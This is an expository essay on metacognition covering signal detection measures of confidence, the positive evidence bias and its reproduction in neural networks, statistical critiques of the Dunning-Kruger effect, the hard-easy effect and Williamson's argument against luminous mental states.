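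A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. An observer's responses to right-tilted patches centre on 1 and those to left-tilted patches on −1, with a spread of 1 on 90% of trials. On the other 10% her attention wanders and the spread is 3. Her confidence ratings have no added noise. Her d' is 1.83 by the usual formulas. If she sets her confidence criteria 1 unit from the centre, her meta-d' is only 1.51 and her M-ratio is 0.82. If she sets them 2 units away, her meta-d' is 0.76 and her M-ratio is 0.42. The two M-ratios differ only because of how cautious she is about claiming high confidence.

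Arnold and colleagues had 19 people judge directions of motion before and after staring at moving dots, which temporarily distorts perceived direction. The staring also changed participants' confidence. A model of motion-sensitive cells in the visual system could account for the results without any metacognitive noise. The model generated distributions that were skewed and had heavier tails than a bell curve. In separate calculations, Arnold and colleagues showed that meta-d' can fall further below d' as either the skew or the heaviness of the tails increases.

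The comparison of 14 models does not answer this objection, since nearly all of those models build on signal detection theory and its bell curves. The experiment with cues does not answer it either, because heavy tails make d' seem lower whenever a person shifts her criterion away from the centre. In the made-up case, d' drops from 1.83 to 1.69 when she moves her criterion to 1. Heavy tails could therefore produce apparent noise in both ordinary choices and confidence ratings.

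The best reply to this objection comes from comparisons in which the visual evidence is plausibly the same. For example, it is hard to see why frontal brain damage in the patients Morales discusses would change the shape of the visual evidence but leave accuracy intact. The objection therefore weakens the inference from a single M-ratio below 1, in both people and language models, more than it weakens the case that self-monitoring can fail on its own.

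### Neglect of evidence against the chosen answer

A display can contain evidence for two opposing answers. Suppose one display gives 3 units of evidence for "up" and 1 for "down", and another gives 6 for "up" and 4 for "down". If both kinds of evidence are equally noisy and only two answers are possible, only the difference matters. It is 2 in both cases, so confidence in "up" should be the same. Someone who considers only the evidence for her chosen answer will be more confident about the second display. Researchers call this tendency the positive evidence bias.

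In *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision*, Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman (2012) gave nineteen people 0.7 seconds to watch a field of dots that moved partly at random. The participants looked towards a target above or below to show which way they thought the dots were moving, and marked their confidence on a continuous scale. Because of the randomness, each display contained slightly more or less upward and downward motion than intended. The researchers kept accuracy at about 67%. They measured the fluctuations in motion and worked out which of them had influenced each judgement.

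In Zylberberg and colleagues' first experiment, choices about the direction of moving dots depended equally on extra motion in the chosen direction and reduced motion in the other. Confidence depended mainly on extra motion in the chosen direction, and the motion influenced it for about 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.73 seconds for the choice. The difference between the effects of evidence for and against the choice on confidence was only just statistically significant, and the two directions of motion were not fully independent because the number of dots was fixed. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which five people compared the brightness of two flickering patches that varied independently, and found the same pattern.

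Maniscalco, Peters and Lau derived a stranger prediction from the bias, that under certain conditions confidence should become less informative as performance improves, and confirmed it in 2016. Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues (2021) describe the task in *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior*. A striped pattern appeared in one of two patches of visual noise, left or right, and people reported the side and their confidence. On one side the pattern always had the same medium contrast, while on the other its contrast varied.

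Suppose the left pattern has a fixed contrast and gives an average of 1.5 units of evidence for "left", while the right pattern gives an average of 1, 2 or 3 units for "right", depending on its contrast. Each kind of evidence has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0 when its pattern is absent. The observer picks the side with more evidence. When she correctly answers "left", her evidence for "left" averages 1.69. When she wrongly answers "left", it averages 0.92 if the right pattern was the faintest, 1.32 if it was the middle one and 1.75 if it was the strongest. She mistakes a strong right pattern for a left one only when noise produces unusually strong evidence for "left". If her confidence depends on that evidence alone, her rare mistakes on the strongest pattern will feel as convincing as her correct "left" answers.

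As the varying pattern became clearer, d' rose. Meta-d' rose for answers that favoured the varying pattern but fell for answers that favoured the fixed one. The weak-evidence view cannot explain why self-judgement got worse for some answers as the evidence got stronger.

Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues trace the bias to brain circuits. Cells that respond to competing stimuli usually inhibit one another, so their activity reflects the difference between the two. Some cells receive less of this inhibition and respond more to the total strength of their preferred stimulus. If confidence depends mostly on those cells, it will track the evidence for the chosen answer. There would then be no reason to expect the same bias in an AI system without this uneven inhibition.

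### Artificial networks with the same bias

Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, found that artificial networks can acquire the bias, so it can arise without brain circuits. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits or photographs of objects and, through a second output, to predict the probability that each classification was correct. They varied the contrast and noise of the images during training, then tested the networks on low-contrast images with little noise and higher-contrast images with more noise, adjusted so that accuracy was equal. Confidence was higher for the higher-contrast images, as it is in people. The networks also reproduced the crossover that Maniscalco, Peters and Lau had found.

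Changing the training images changed the bias:

| What varied during training | Effect on confidence at equal accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contrast and noise | Higher for strong, noisy images, by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Contrast only | Higher for strong, noisy images, by 0.27 |
| Noise only | Higher for faint, clean images |
| Both, at a fixed ratio | No bias |

A network that has seen only changes in contrast learns that high contrast predicts success, so it makes sense for its confidence to rise with contrast. In general, networks trained under a given regime had the highest meta-d' when tested under that regime. The bias looks like an error only because experimenters test people on stimuli with an unusual balance of contrast and noise. On this account, the bias depends on how well training matches testing, so any learning system could have it.

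The same networks could also develop something like blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to stimuli they say they cannot see. Webb and colleagues reduced activity in the first layer of trained networks to a hundredth of its normal strength. The networks still classified images well, but their meta-d' fell to about zero, whereas in intact networks it roughly equalled d'. A system that learns to monitor itself on signals of one strength may therefore fail to do so on much weaker ones, even when those signals still support good answers. The cause of such a fault near threshold would not be specific to humans.

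Later work has supported the idea that the bias can be rational but has changed the explanation. Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, point out that a person who must choose between two answers may still have other possibilities in mind. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the evidence for each possibility, all of them equally likely beforehand. If the average evidence for the true one is 1 and the spread is 1, the ideal confidence in the first answer is

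e^(x₁) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(x_k))

where k is the number of possibilities. With two possibilities and evidence of 2 and 1, this gives 73%. Raising the evidence to 3 and 2 leaves it at 73%, because only the difference matters. Now add eight further possibilities, each with evidence of 0. Confidence is 41% in the first case and 57% in the second. Extra evidence for both leading answers helps each of them against the other eight, so total evidence now legitimately matters.

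Kozyra and colleagues tested the idea by training networks like Webb's on two to ten digits. Networks that had learned more digits showed a stronger bias, with accuracy held at 55%. Their calculations also showed that considering more possibilities lowers metacognitive efficiency in a two-choice task. An observer can thus have a low M-ratio without any noise in her confidence, because she is answering a broader question than the experimenter asked.

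People's confidence can depend on their goal, which favours this explanation over one based on training images alone. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patches had more dots, and confidence rose with the total number of dots. When they asked which had fewer, confidence fell as the total rose. As Kozyra and colleagues observe, a bias fixed by past images should not reverse as soon as the question changes.

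Some researchers doubt that people neglect contrary evidence at all. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, a 2024 study, argues that the early experiments compared the neglect model with too few alternatives, and that it usually does worse than models based on metacognitive noise or reliance on visibility when more models are compared. In the comparison of 14 models, pure neglect was among the worst for the letters and the tilted patches but the best for the moving dots.

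These human biases may therefore have several causes, and at least two of them could apply to AI. A language model chooses among thousands of possible words and converts its scores for them into probabilities with a function of the same form as Kozyra's. This makes a similar bias plausible but does not prove that there is one. The networks in these studies were small image classifiers that learned confidence from feedback on their own accuracy, and the confidence a chatbot states in words may have a different origin.

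### Reporting that something was absent

Kanai, Walsh and Tseng (2010) asked what people know about their own failures to see. Participants tried to detect a target in six tasks and rated their confidence. Three tasks weakened or suppressed the image by lowering its contrast, following it with a mask, or flashing a competing image. The other three strained attention with a second task, a rapid stream of images, or uncertainty about where the target would appear. People were less confident after missing a target than after correctly reporting that there was none, but only in the tasks that strained attention.

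*An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance* (Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of failure at matched accuracy. Thirty-five students watched streams of pictures, with each picture shown for a twentieth of a second, and looked for an animal in two blue ones. On some trials the second blue picture was clear but came 250 milliseconds after the first, when people often miss a target because they are still processing the previous one. On others it came later but was partly scrambled. Participants were right about the second picture on 70% of trials when it was clear and 69% when it was scrambled. When they said an animal was present, their confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well in both conditions. When they said there was none, their confidence separated them better for the clear pictures,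 though the difference was barely significant.

One explanation is that people know when their attention was occupied and doubt a "no" they gave at such a moment. Kellij and colleagues favour an explanation based on the spread of the evidence. Pictures scrambled to different degrees, or showing animals in different poses, may produce more variable responses than pure noise does.

Suppose an observer's responses average 0 when there is no animal and 2 when there is one, and she says "yes" above 1. If the spread is 1 in both cases, her misses lie much closer to the criterion than her correct "no" answers, as before (0.53 against 1.29 on average). If the spread for animals is 2, her misses average 1.28 from the criterion, so distance hardly separates them from correct "no" answers. Her correct "yes" answers now average 2.02 from it, compared with 0.53 for false alarms. If an animal appeared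 on half of the trials, even an observer who made ideal use of this evidence could never be more than 80% sure that one was absent, but she could be almost certain that one was present.

The same explanation may apply to Meuwese and colleagues (2014), who found that participants judged the accuracy of their own answers less well when detecting animals than when sorting them into categories. One of the two answers in the detection task is that nothing was there, while both answers in the sorting task rest on something the person saw.

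If unequal spread in the evidence causes the asymmetry, any detector whose responses vary more when a signal is present than when it is absent would share it. An AI system asked whether it notices a planted state could be such a detector. A habit of answering "no" is a separate issue because it concerns the criterion for answering "yes". If people instead rely on knowing that their attention had lapsed, an AI system would show the human pattern only if it had access to a comparable record of its own processing.

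Neither explanation covers everything that people do in detection. *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* (Mazor, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2023) compared people in four experiments with models that make ideal use of noisy evidence. Two of the models reproduced the positive evidence bias that people show when choosing between two stimuli. None could explain why, in detection, people were more confident that a bright stimulus was present when one of the stimuli on the screen was unusually dark, even though its darkness was no evidence that another was bright. This is a better candidate for a specifically human error than the positive evidence bias, because there is no obvious reason why training a system to predict its own accuracy would produce it.

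## Self-assessment at the edge of expertise

As with perception, the worst performers on tests of knowledge and skill often seem to be the worst judges of themselves. In the best-known study, *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave Cornell University students a test and then asked them how well they had done. The lowest scorers overestimated themselves the most, and the highest scorers slightly underestimated themselves. Psychologists call this pattern the Dunning-Kruger effect. It would be a counterpart to the perceptual pattern if low scorers simply had little evidence about which of their answers were right, but Kruger and Dunning thought that something more was wrong.

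### Four tests of students' self-knowledge

In the first study, students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and Kruger and Dunning compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. The other studies used questions with definite answers: logic problems from a law school admission test guide, grammar questions, and logic puzzles about cards. Students estimated their percentile, from 0 for the bottom of the group to 99 for the top, with 50 as the average. In the last three studies, they also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly. The table gives averages for the lowest-scoring quarter.

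| Test | Students tested | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Questions right | Estimated questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 65 | 12 | 58 | – | – |
| Logic | 45 | 12 | 62 | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 53 | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |

The pattern also appears in ordinary exams. In a later study, *Unskilled and unaware*, students in the bottom quarter scored 46.8 on average but thought they had scored 71.0.

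Kruger and Dunning explained the errors of low scorers by a "dual burden". The skill needed to answer a question is often the same skill needed to judge the answer, so people who lack it make mistakes and also fail to notice them. Someone who does not know when to write "whom" will choose the wrong word and see nothing wrong with it on rereading. The highest scorers underestimated their rank. On the grammar test they were at the 89th percentile but put themselves at the 70th, although they estimated their number of correct answers almost perfectly (16.9 against an actual 16.4). Kruger and Dunning concluded that these students wrongly assumed their classmates had done equally well.

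Several weeks later, students who had scored in the top and bottom quarters of the grammar study each graded five classmates' tests. The grades top scorers gave had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for bottom scorers. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.) After seeing the other tests, top scorers raised their estimates of their own rank, but bottom scorers did not lower theirs.

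The card study tested whether teaching people the skill would improve their self-assessment. A typical puzzle showed four cards, A, 7, B and 4, and a rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over the A and the 4, since a vowel behind the 4 would break it. After the test, half of the students received a short lesson in this kind of reasoning. Then all the students marked each of their own answers as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, students who had the lesson correctly judged an average of 9.3 of their 10 answers, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. The students who had the lesson also lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the others raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

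The result shows that people can miss their own errors because they lack knowledge, but it doesn't show that their self-monitoring was faulty. A student who has just learned the right method can check her old answers against it, almost as she would with an answer key, so the weak-evidence view predicts the same improvement. The measure of self-knowledge also depends on test performance. A student who marks all her answers as right without thinking about any of them gets 10 out of 10 for self-knowledge if she solved every puzzle and 0 if she solved none.

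### How noise and optimism produce the pattern

Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, proposed an explanation that doesn't require good and poor performers to differ in insight. It combines regression to the mean with people's tendency to think they are better than average. Regression to the mean occurs here because self-estimates follow actual performance only loosely, so people with extreme scores tend to give less extreme estimates.

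An invented group shows how the two combine. On average its members put themselves at the 65th percentile, and their estimates rise by 0.3 points for each point of true rank:

estimated percentile = 65 + 0.3 × (true percentile − 50)

Individual estimates scatter around this line by the same amount at every rank, so low scorers are no worse than anyone else at judging their own rank.

| Quarter of the group | Average true percentile | Average estimate | Error |
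|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 53.75 | +41.25 |
| Second | 37.5 | 61.25 | +23.75 |
| Third | 62.5 | 68.75 | +6.25 |
| Top | 87.5 | 76.25 | −11.25 |

The bottom quarter overestimates its rank by about 41 points, and the top quarter underestimates its rank by about 11. These figures look much like Kruger and Dunning's.

Kruger and Dunning considered regression but rejected it as the whole explanation, because regression alone should produce errors of similar size at both ends. In the invented group, both errors would be about 26 points if the average estimate were 50. Adding 15 points of general optimism increases the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top. Krueger and Mueller repeated the research and found no sign that differences in self-monitoring explained the errors. When they allowed for either regression or the better-than-average effect, the errors were no longer lopsided.

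In a survey during the Covid-19 pandemic, people's ratings of their own knowledge hardly varied with how much they knew. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claessens and colleagues gave 2,043 hospital visitors a quiz about the virus. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their knowledge at close to 7 out of 10. Subtracting quiz scores from these nearly constant ratings makes the least knowledgeable people look the most overconfident. Language models with different scores would show the same pattern if they all rated themselves 7 out of 10.

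### Looking for a difference in insight

The statistical explanation shows that the pattern could arise without a difference in insight, but a difference might still exist. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, tested for one by asking 929 members of the public to rate their own intelligence and then complete a reasoning test. If less able people had less insight, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the trend relating self-estimates to test scores, and that trend should be curved rather than straight. The scatter did not differ significantly across the range of scores, and the trend was essentially straight.

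Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, found a difference with much larger samples. They gave Kruger and Dunning's grammar questions to 3,515 people online and the logic questions to 3,543, and compared two models of how a person estimates her score. Both models assume that she combines her prior expectations of how well she will do with her impressions of which answers were right, and that each impression has a probability ε of being mistaken. In the first model ε is the same for everyone, while in the second it falls as the person's true score rises, as the dual-burden explanation requires.

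A simplified version shows why even the first model produces the familiar pattern. If a person answers a share s of the questions correctly, the share that seem right to her is

s × (1 − ε) + (1 − s) × ε

Suppose ε, the chance of misjudging whether an answer is right, is 0.4 and the test has 20 questions. On average, someone with 5 correct answers will recognise 3 of them and mistakenly accept 6 of the 15 wrong ones, so 9 will seem right. Someone with 15 correct answers will have 11 that seem right. Their true scores differ by 10, but the numbers of answers that seem right to them differ by only 2. If both also expected to do well, their estimates would both be higher.

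The second model fitted better on both tests, and the statistical evidence for it was strong. On the grammar test, the best-fitting ε fell from 0.45 for someone with no correct answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. On the logic test it fell from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 0.35.

The difference is still small. Letting ε vary reduced the squared error of the model's predictions by about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. In the simplified example, the varying grammar values raise the number of answers that seem right from 9 to 9.25 for the low scorer and from 11 to 11.25 for the high scorer. Jansen and colleagues note that the models differ most at the extremes, where the study had few participants.

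Later studies disagree about whether the effect exists but give little reason to think it is large. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, analysed grammar and logic test results from two samples of about 3,500 people each. He could attribute at most an overestimate of 7 to 9 percentile points to a real Dunning-Kruger effect, and only in about 0.2% of participants, or roughly seven people per sample, all of whom had scored no better than chance. Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, studied creative thinking in groups of 425 and 317 people and found no strong evidence of the effect. However, Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, found the effect in a British study that had followed people from birth. They measured ability with 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, which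 should make the measure less vulnerable to luck on a single test.

Even a clear difference in ε could come from weak knowledge or poor self-monitoring. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to compare people's confidence with what their knowledge allows, as they do in perception experiments.

### Confidence in single answers

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, made that comparison. They gave 151 students and graduates puzzles that involved choosing which of two shapes completed a grid. Participants solved 48 puzzles to establish their skill, then another 90, rating their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Finally, they estimated their rank and score on those 90. Measuring skill on separate puzzles prevents one form of regression, in which people who were merely unlucky on the test count as unskilled and also seem to overestimate themselves.

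In their final estimates, less skilled participants overestimated themselves more, as usual (skill and overestimation correlated at −0.57 for rank and −0.43 for score). In their ratings of single answers, they had lower meta-d', meaning that their confidence separated right from wrong answers less well. But their metacognitive efficiency was no lower (its correlation with d' was −0.13, with an uncertainty range of −0.29 to 0.05), so they used about the same share of their available evidence as better performers did, although they had less evidence available.

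Rahnev found the same result when he varied the difficulty of visual tasks, so the finding supports extending the weak-evidence view from faint images to reasoning puzzles. The study is weaker evidence against a small deficit, because efficiency is meta-d' divided by d'. Any error in measuring d' pushes measured d' and efficiency in opposite directions, which could hide a slight tendency for better performers to be more efficient. McIntosh and colleagues also had to exclude six extreme values, all from people with a low d'.

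Poor performers in the study were less confident than good ones, contrary to their popular image. Everyone had similarly low confidence when wrong, but good performers were much more confident when right. The 2026 study by McIntosh and colleagues found the same when 537 British adults answered 30 true-or-false questions about viruses and probability. Their confidence, measured with equal weight on right and wrong answers, averaged about 2.0 out of 4 at the lowest level of knowledge and 2.7 at the highest.

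These ratings do not establish that poor performers are well calibrated. In the 2026 study, a rating of 2 meant "a little confident", which might still be too high for someone who is guessing. In the puzzle study, the poorest performers gave an average rating of about 2.3. McIntosh and colleagues consider this appropriate because the best performers gave similar ratings to their wrong answers. That comparison shows how people use the scale, but not whether their confidence matches their accuracy, because they did not rate their confidence as a percentage.

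The puzzle study also supports the explanation based on noise and optimism. Participants' estimates of their rank averaged 58, which was slightly optimistic, and the worst performers overestimated by more than the best underestimated. When the same participants estimated their score on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect), their estimates were pessimistic, averaging 62 when the true average was 78, and the best performers made the larger errors. A lack of insight specific to poor performers would not explain both patterns.

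### Why hard questions bring overconfidence

The Dunning-Kruger effect concerns differences in ability between people, while the hard-easy effect concerns differences in difficulty between questions. In the hard-easy effect, people are overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* cites work by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) and treats the two effects as related, since a task can be hard because of its content or because the person lacks skill. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) links them more directly, with an experiment that divided participants into three levels of ability. The hard-easy effect appeared at every level, and the least able were the most overconfident at the middle and high levels of difficulty. A task that is easy for one person can be hard for another, so the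 Dunning-Kruger effect may follow from the hard-easy effect.

Unreliable judgements of difficulty can produce part of the hard-easy effect without any bias. Imagine a woman who answers equal numbers of hard, middling and easy two-choice questions, and gets 55% of the hard ones, 75% of the middling ones and 95% of the easy ones right. She can't tell exactly how hard each question is, so her best policy is to keep her confidence closer to her overall average of 75%. Suppose her confidence moves only half as far from that average as her accuracy does. It will then be 65% on the hard questions, 75% on the middling ones and 85% on the easy ones. She is overconfident by 10 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 10 on the easy ones, but her average confidence equals her average accuracy.

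The way researchers sort questions can exaggerate the effect. Suppose 20 people answer a set of questions. Each person has a 75% chance of getting any question right and always reports 75% confidence. By chance, 13 or fewer people will be right on about a fifth of the questions, and 17 or more will be right on another fifth. A researcher who labels the first group of questions "hard" and the second "easy" will find overconfidence on the hard questions and underconfidence on the easy ones, although all the questions are equally difficult and everyone is perfectly calibrated. Researchers can avoid this problem by judging difficulty from one group of people and measuring confidence in another.

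Neither kind of noise explains why people are overconfident on average. In Jansen and colleagues' grammar study, participants answered 10.2 of the 20 questions correctly but thought they had answered 12.5 correctly. In their logic study, the averages were 9.5 and 10.9. Students in Kruger and Dunning's first logic study were more accurate on average, estimating 13.3 correct answers when they had 12.9. The bottom quarter overestimated its score by 4.6 questions and the top quarter underestimated its score by 2.9, which is roughly what noise without much general optimism would produce. General optimism varies across tasks and groups, while the pull towards the middle appears in both papers.

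People can also overestimate their score while underestimating their rank. Moore and Small (2007), in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, observe that people think they are better than others at easy tasks and worse than others at difficult ones. They attribute this to people knowing more about their own performance than about other people's, an explanation that doesn't require any wish to look good. Suppose everyone expects 60% on a quiz, but it is very hard and everyone scores 20%. A participant notices that she is struggling and lowers her estimate of her own score to 36%. She has less information about the others, so she lowers her estimate of theirs only to 48%. She has overestimated her score by 16 points and still believes she did worse than average. On a very easy quiz, she would underestimate her score but believe she had beaten the others, for the same reason. A claim that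 people are "overconfident on hard tasks" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it concerns scores or ranks.

### Unpredictability and overconfidence

The idea that people judge themselves worst at the edge of competence combines two problems that occur in different places. One is that a person can't predict whether her answer will be right, and the other is that she expects to be right more often than she is.

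On open-ended questions, a person who has no idea of the answer will almost always be wrong. If she knows only her chance of success on a type of question, her best prediction is "right" when that chance is above 50% and "wrong" when it is below. The table also includes the stated confidence of a hypothetical person who is somewhat optimistic overall and whose confidence falls half as fast as her accuracy.

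| Chance of being right | How often the best prediction fails | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 80% | −10 points |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 10% | 10% | 40% | +30 points |

Predictions fail most often in the middle row, where she is right half the time. Her overconfidence is greatest in the bottom row, on questions well beyond her competence. Yet the outcomes there are easy to predict, since an observer who expected her to fail every question would be right nine times out of ten.

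The two problems also have different remedies. She could remove most of her error on the questions she almost always gets wrong just by lowering her confidence. On the questions she gets right half the time, she would need further evidence, such as a reference book, to tell which answers are right.

On two-choice questions, a person who guesses is right half the time, so outcomes are least predictable when the person knows nothing about the answer, rather than midway between guessing and a perfect score. Only misleading evidence can make someone do worse than chance in the long run.

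### Partial knowledge

Kruger and Dunning point out that most people know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. To overestimate herself, a person must have enough knowledge, theory or experience to think she can produce a correct answer. This implies that overconfidence should be greatest among people who know a little and lower among those who know nothing. Kruger and Dunning also limit their explanation to fields where knowing the rules is most of the skill. It doesn't cover golf, for example, because a poor golfer may understand the game well and can see that her ball has landed in the wrong place.

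Research on novices supports part of this account. Kruger and Dunning cite studies showing that physics novices are less accurate than experts at judging how difficult a problem is, and that chess novices are worse at predicting how many times they will need to see a position before they can reproduce it. But inaccurate self-assessments can be too low as well as too high, and Kruger and Dunning acknowledge that these studies did not test whether novices overestimated themselves.

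Misleading evidence seems to explain strong overconfidence better than weak evidence does. In the card puzzles, the bottom quarter solved almost none but believed they had solved more than half. Someone who thinks that testing a rule means looking for cases that fit it might turn over the A and the 7 in the example. She would make the same mistake on every puzzle, but she wouldn't feel she was guessing, because her answers would be consistent and seem right by her own method. *Dunning-Kruger Effect* reports a similar result from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have wrong answers that come quickly to mind. One question is how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes easily to mind, but the answer is five. People who gave these intuitive wrong answers were more likely to be overconfident.

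In The Psychologist, Dunning answers the charge that the effect is merely statistical and gives an example from outside the laboratory. In a 2021 study by Lyons and colleagues, the people who were worst at telling fake news from real news showed little awareness of their failures and were the most willing to trust and spread false stories. McIntosh and colleagues also allow for such exceptions in their 2022 study. They suggest that low competence may go with high confidence when people have a mistaken idea of the task, but not when their grasp of it is merely weak or noisy.

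A person with a wrong rule may use all the evidence she has and still be confidently wrong, because the evidence supports the wrong answer. Neither the weak-evidence view nor a fault in self-monitoring fully describes such cases. Signal detection theory can represent them as responses far on the wrong side of the criterion, but the ideal observer avoids overconfidence only because she knows how often such responses occur. Someone who does not suspect that her rule is wrong does not know this.

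Professional training does not remove the risk of overconfidence, because it gives doctors partial knowledge of many conditions. Kruger and Dunning list diagnosing acute disseminated encephalomyelitis, a rare inflammation of the brain and spinal cord, among the things most people know they can't do. But a doctor who has never seen a case may attribute several of the symptoms to a more familiar disease and feel sure of the wrong diagnosis. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on doctors' self-assessment, lists medicine among the fields in which poor performers overestimate themselves. It largely accepts the dual-burden explanation, because checking an answer usually takes much the same knowledge as producing it. However, comparing doctors' overall self-ratings with their test scores is prone to the same statistical errors as comparing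 students'. Confidence ratings for individual diagnoses, on both easy and hard cases, are a better test of whether a doctor knows when to seek a second opinion.

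## The view that knowing one's own states requires a margin for error

Research on perception and expertise measures how often people misjudge themselves. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that self-knowledge would be limited even if people never misjudged themselves. He opposes the old view, held by Descartes, that nothing in one's own mind is hidden from oneself. In *Cognitive homelessness*, he describes a constant temptation in philosophy to suppose that there is some realm where nothing is hidden from us.

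Williamson calls a condition luminous if, whenever it obtains, a person is in a position to know that it does. Being in pain and feeling cold are the usual candidates. He argues that neither is luminous, and that the only luminous conditions are trivial ones that obtain in every case or in none, such as existing.

### The argument line by line

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so if she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. The change is so gradual that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. If noon comes six hours after dawn, the morning contains 21.6 million milliseconds. The argument uses four claims, which Srinivasan sets out roughly as follows:

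- Luminosity: if she feels cold at a given moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
- Margin: if she knows at a given moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold one millisecond later.
- Beginning: she feels cold at dawn.
- End: she does not feel cold at noon.

These claims cannot all be true:

1. She feels cold at dawn (Beginning).
2. So she knows at dawn that she feels cold (Luminosity).
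3. So she feels cold one millisecond after dawn (Margin).
4. So she knows at that moment that she feels cold (Luminosity).
5. So she feels cold two milliseconds after dawn (Margin).

After 21.6 million rounds of this reasoning, we reach the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts End. The description of the morning guarantees Beginning and End, so either Luminosity or Margin is false. Williamson rejects Luminosity and concludes that at some moment the woman feels cold without being in a position to know it.

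The argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing enough grains does. That paradox depends on the vagueness of "heap", whereas Williamson's argument does not need "cold" to be vague. Srinivasan imagines an exact border, where a person is in the condition if she has at least 100 units of some sensation but not if she has 99. The argument still concerns the last moment before she crosses that border.

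Similar reasoning applies to any condition that can fade by small steps. Berker's *Luminosity Regained* mentions an agonising pain that slowly subsides, someone seeing a computer through increasingly blurred eyes, and two words whose meanings drift apart.

### Why knowledge might need a margin

Williamson derives Margin from the idea that knowledge requires safety. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong. Someone who correctly guesses which number a friend is thinking of does not know the number, because she could easily have made the same guess when it was wrong. In Srinivasan's example, a person looks through a window and correctly believes that it is raining, but a prankster has put up a screen outside showing an image of rain. She would have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped, so her belief is not knowledge.

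Safety alone does not yield Margin, because it rules out only false beliefs in close cases, whereas Margin requires the condition itself to still hold a moment later. If the woman stopped believing that she felt cold in the same millisecond that she stopped feeling cold, she would never have a false belief. A further premise, that anyone who believes she feels cold at one moment still believes it a millisecond later, could close the gap, but it would also imply that the woman still believes it at noon.

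Srinivasan fills this gap with a weaker premise. A person who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and believes that it holds a lot of marbles is disposed to believe the same about a jar of 999, even if she sometimes doesn't. Similarly, a woman who believes that she feels cold is disposed to believe it when she feels very slightly warmer. Even if she stops believing it at exactly the millisecond she stops feeling cold, she could easily have believed it for one millisecond more, when it would have been false. Her belief at the last moment she feels cold is therefore true but unsafe.

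Berker considered a premise of this kind and thought it led to an absurdity. If every case has a close neighbour in which the feeling is a little warmer and the belief is the same, enough steps lead to a possible person who feels unbearably hot and believes she feels cold. Srinivasan replies that this person would be in a very different situation from the woman in the example, and that such people may be possible. Long psychological priming, or a philosophical theory that made someone distrust her own feelings, might produce one.

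Srinivasan's premise is about how humans form beliefs, and she accepts that other possible creatures could be luminous. So even if the premise is true of people, it may not be true of an AI system.

### The margin in numbers

Suppose the strength of a cold feeling runs from 0 to 100, and a person feels cold at 50 or above. Suppose also that two cases are close if their strengths differ by no more than 5. At 52, there is a close case at 49 in which she does not feel cold, so she cannot know that she feels cold. At 55, the close cases run from 50 to 60. She feels cold in all of them, so she can know it.

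Knowing that one knows requires a further margin. At 57 the woman knows that she feels cold, but she does not know it in the close case at 53, so at 57 she cannot know that she knows. She needs a strength of at least 60 to know that she knows, because at that level, in every close case, she knows that she feels cold.

| Strength | Feels cold | Can know that she feels cold | Can know that she knows |
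|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | No | No | No |
| 52 | Yes | No | No |
| 57 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 62 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each extra level of knowledge requires a strength 5 units higher. The tenth level requires a strength of 100, and an eleventh is impossible on this scale.

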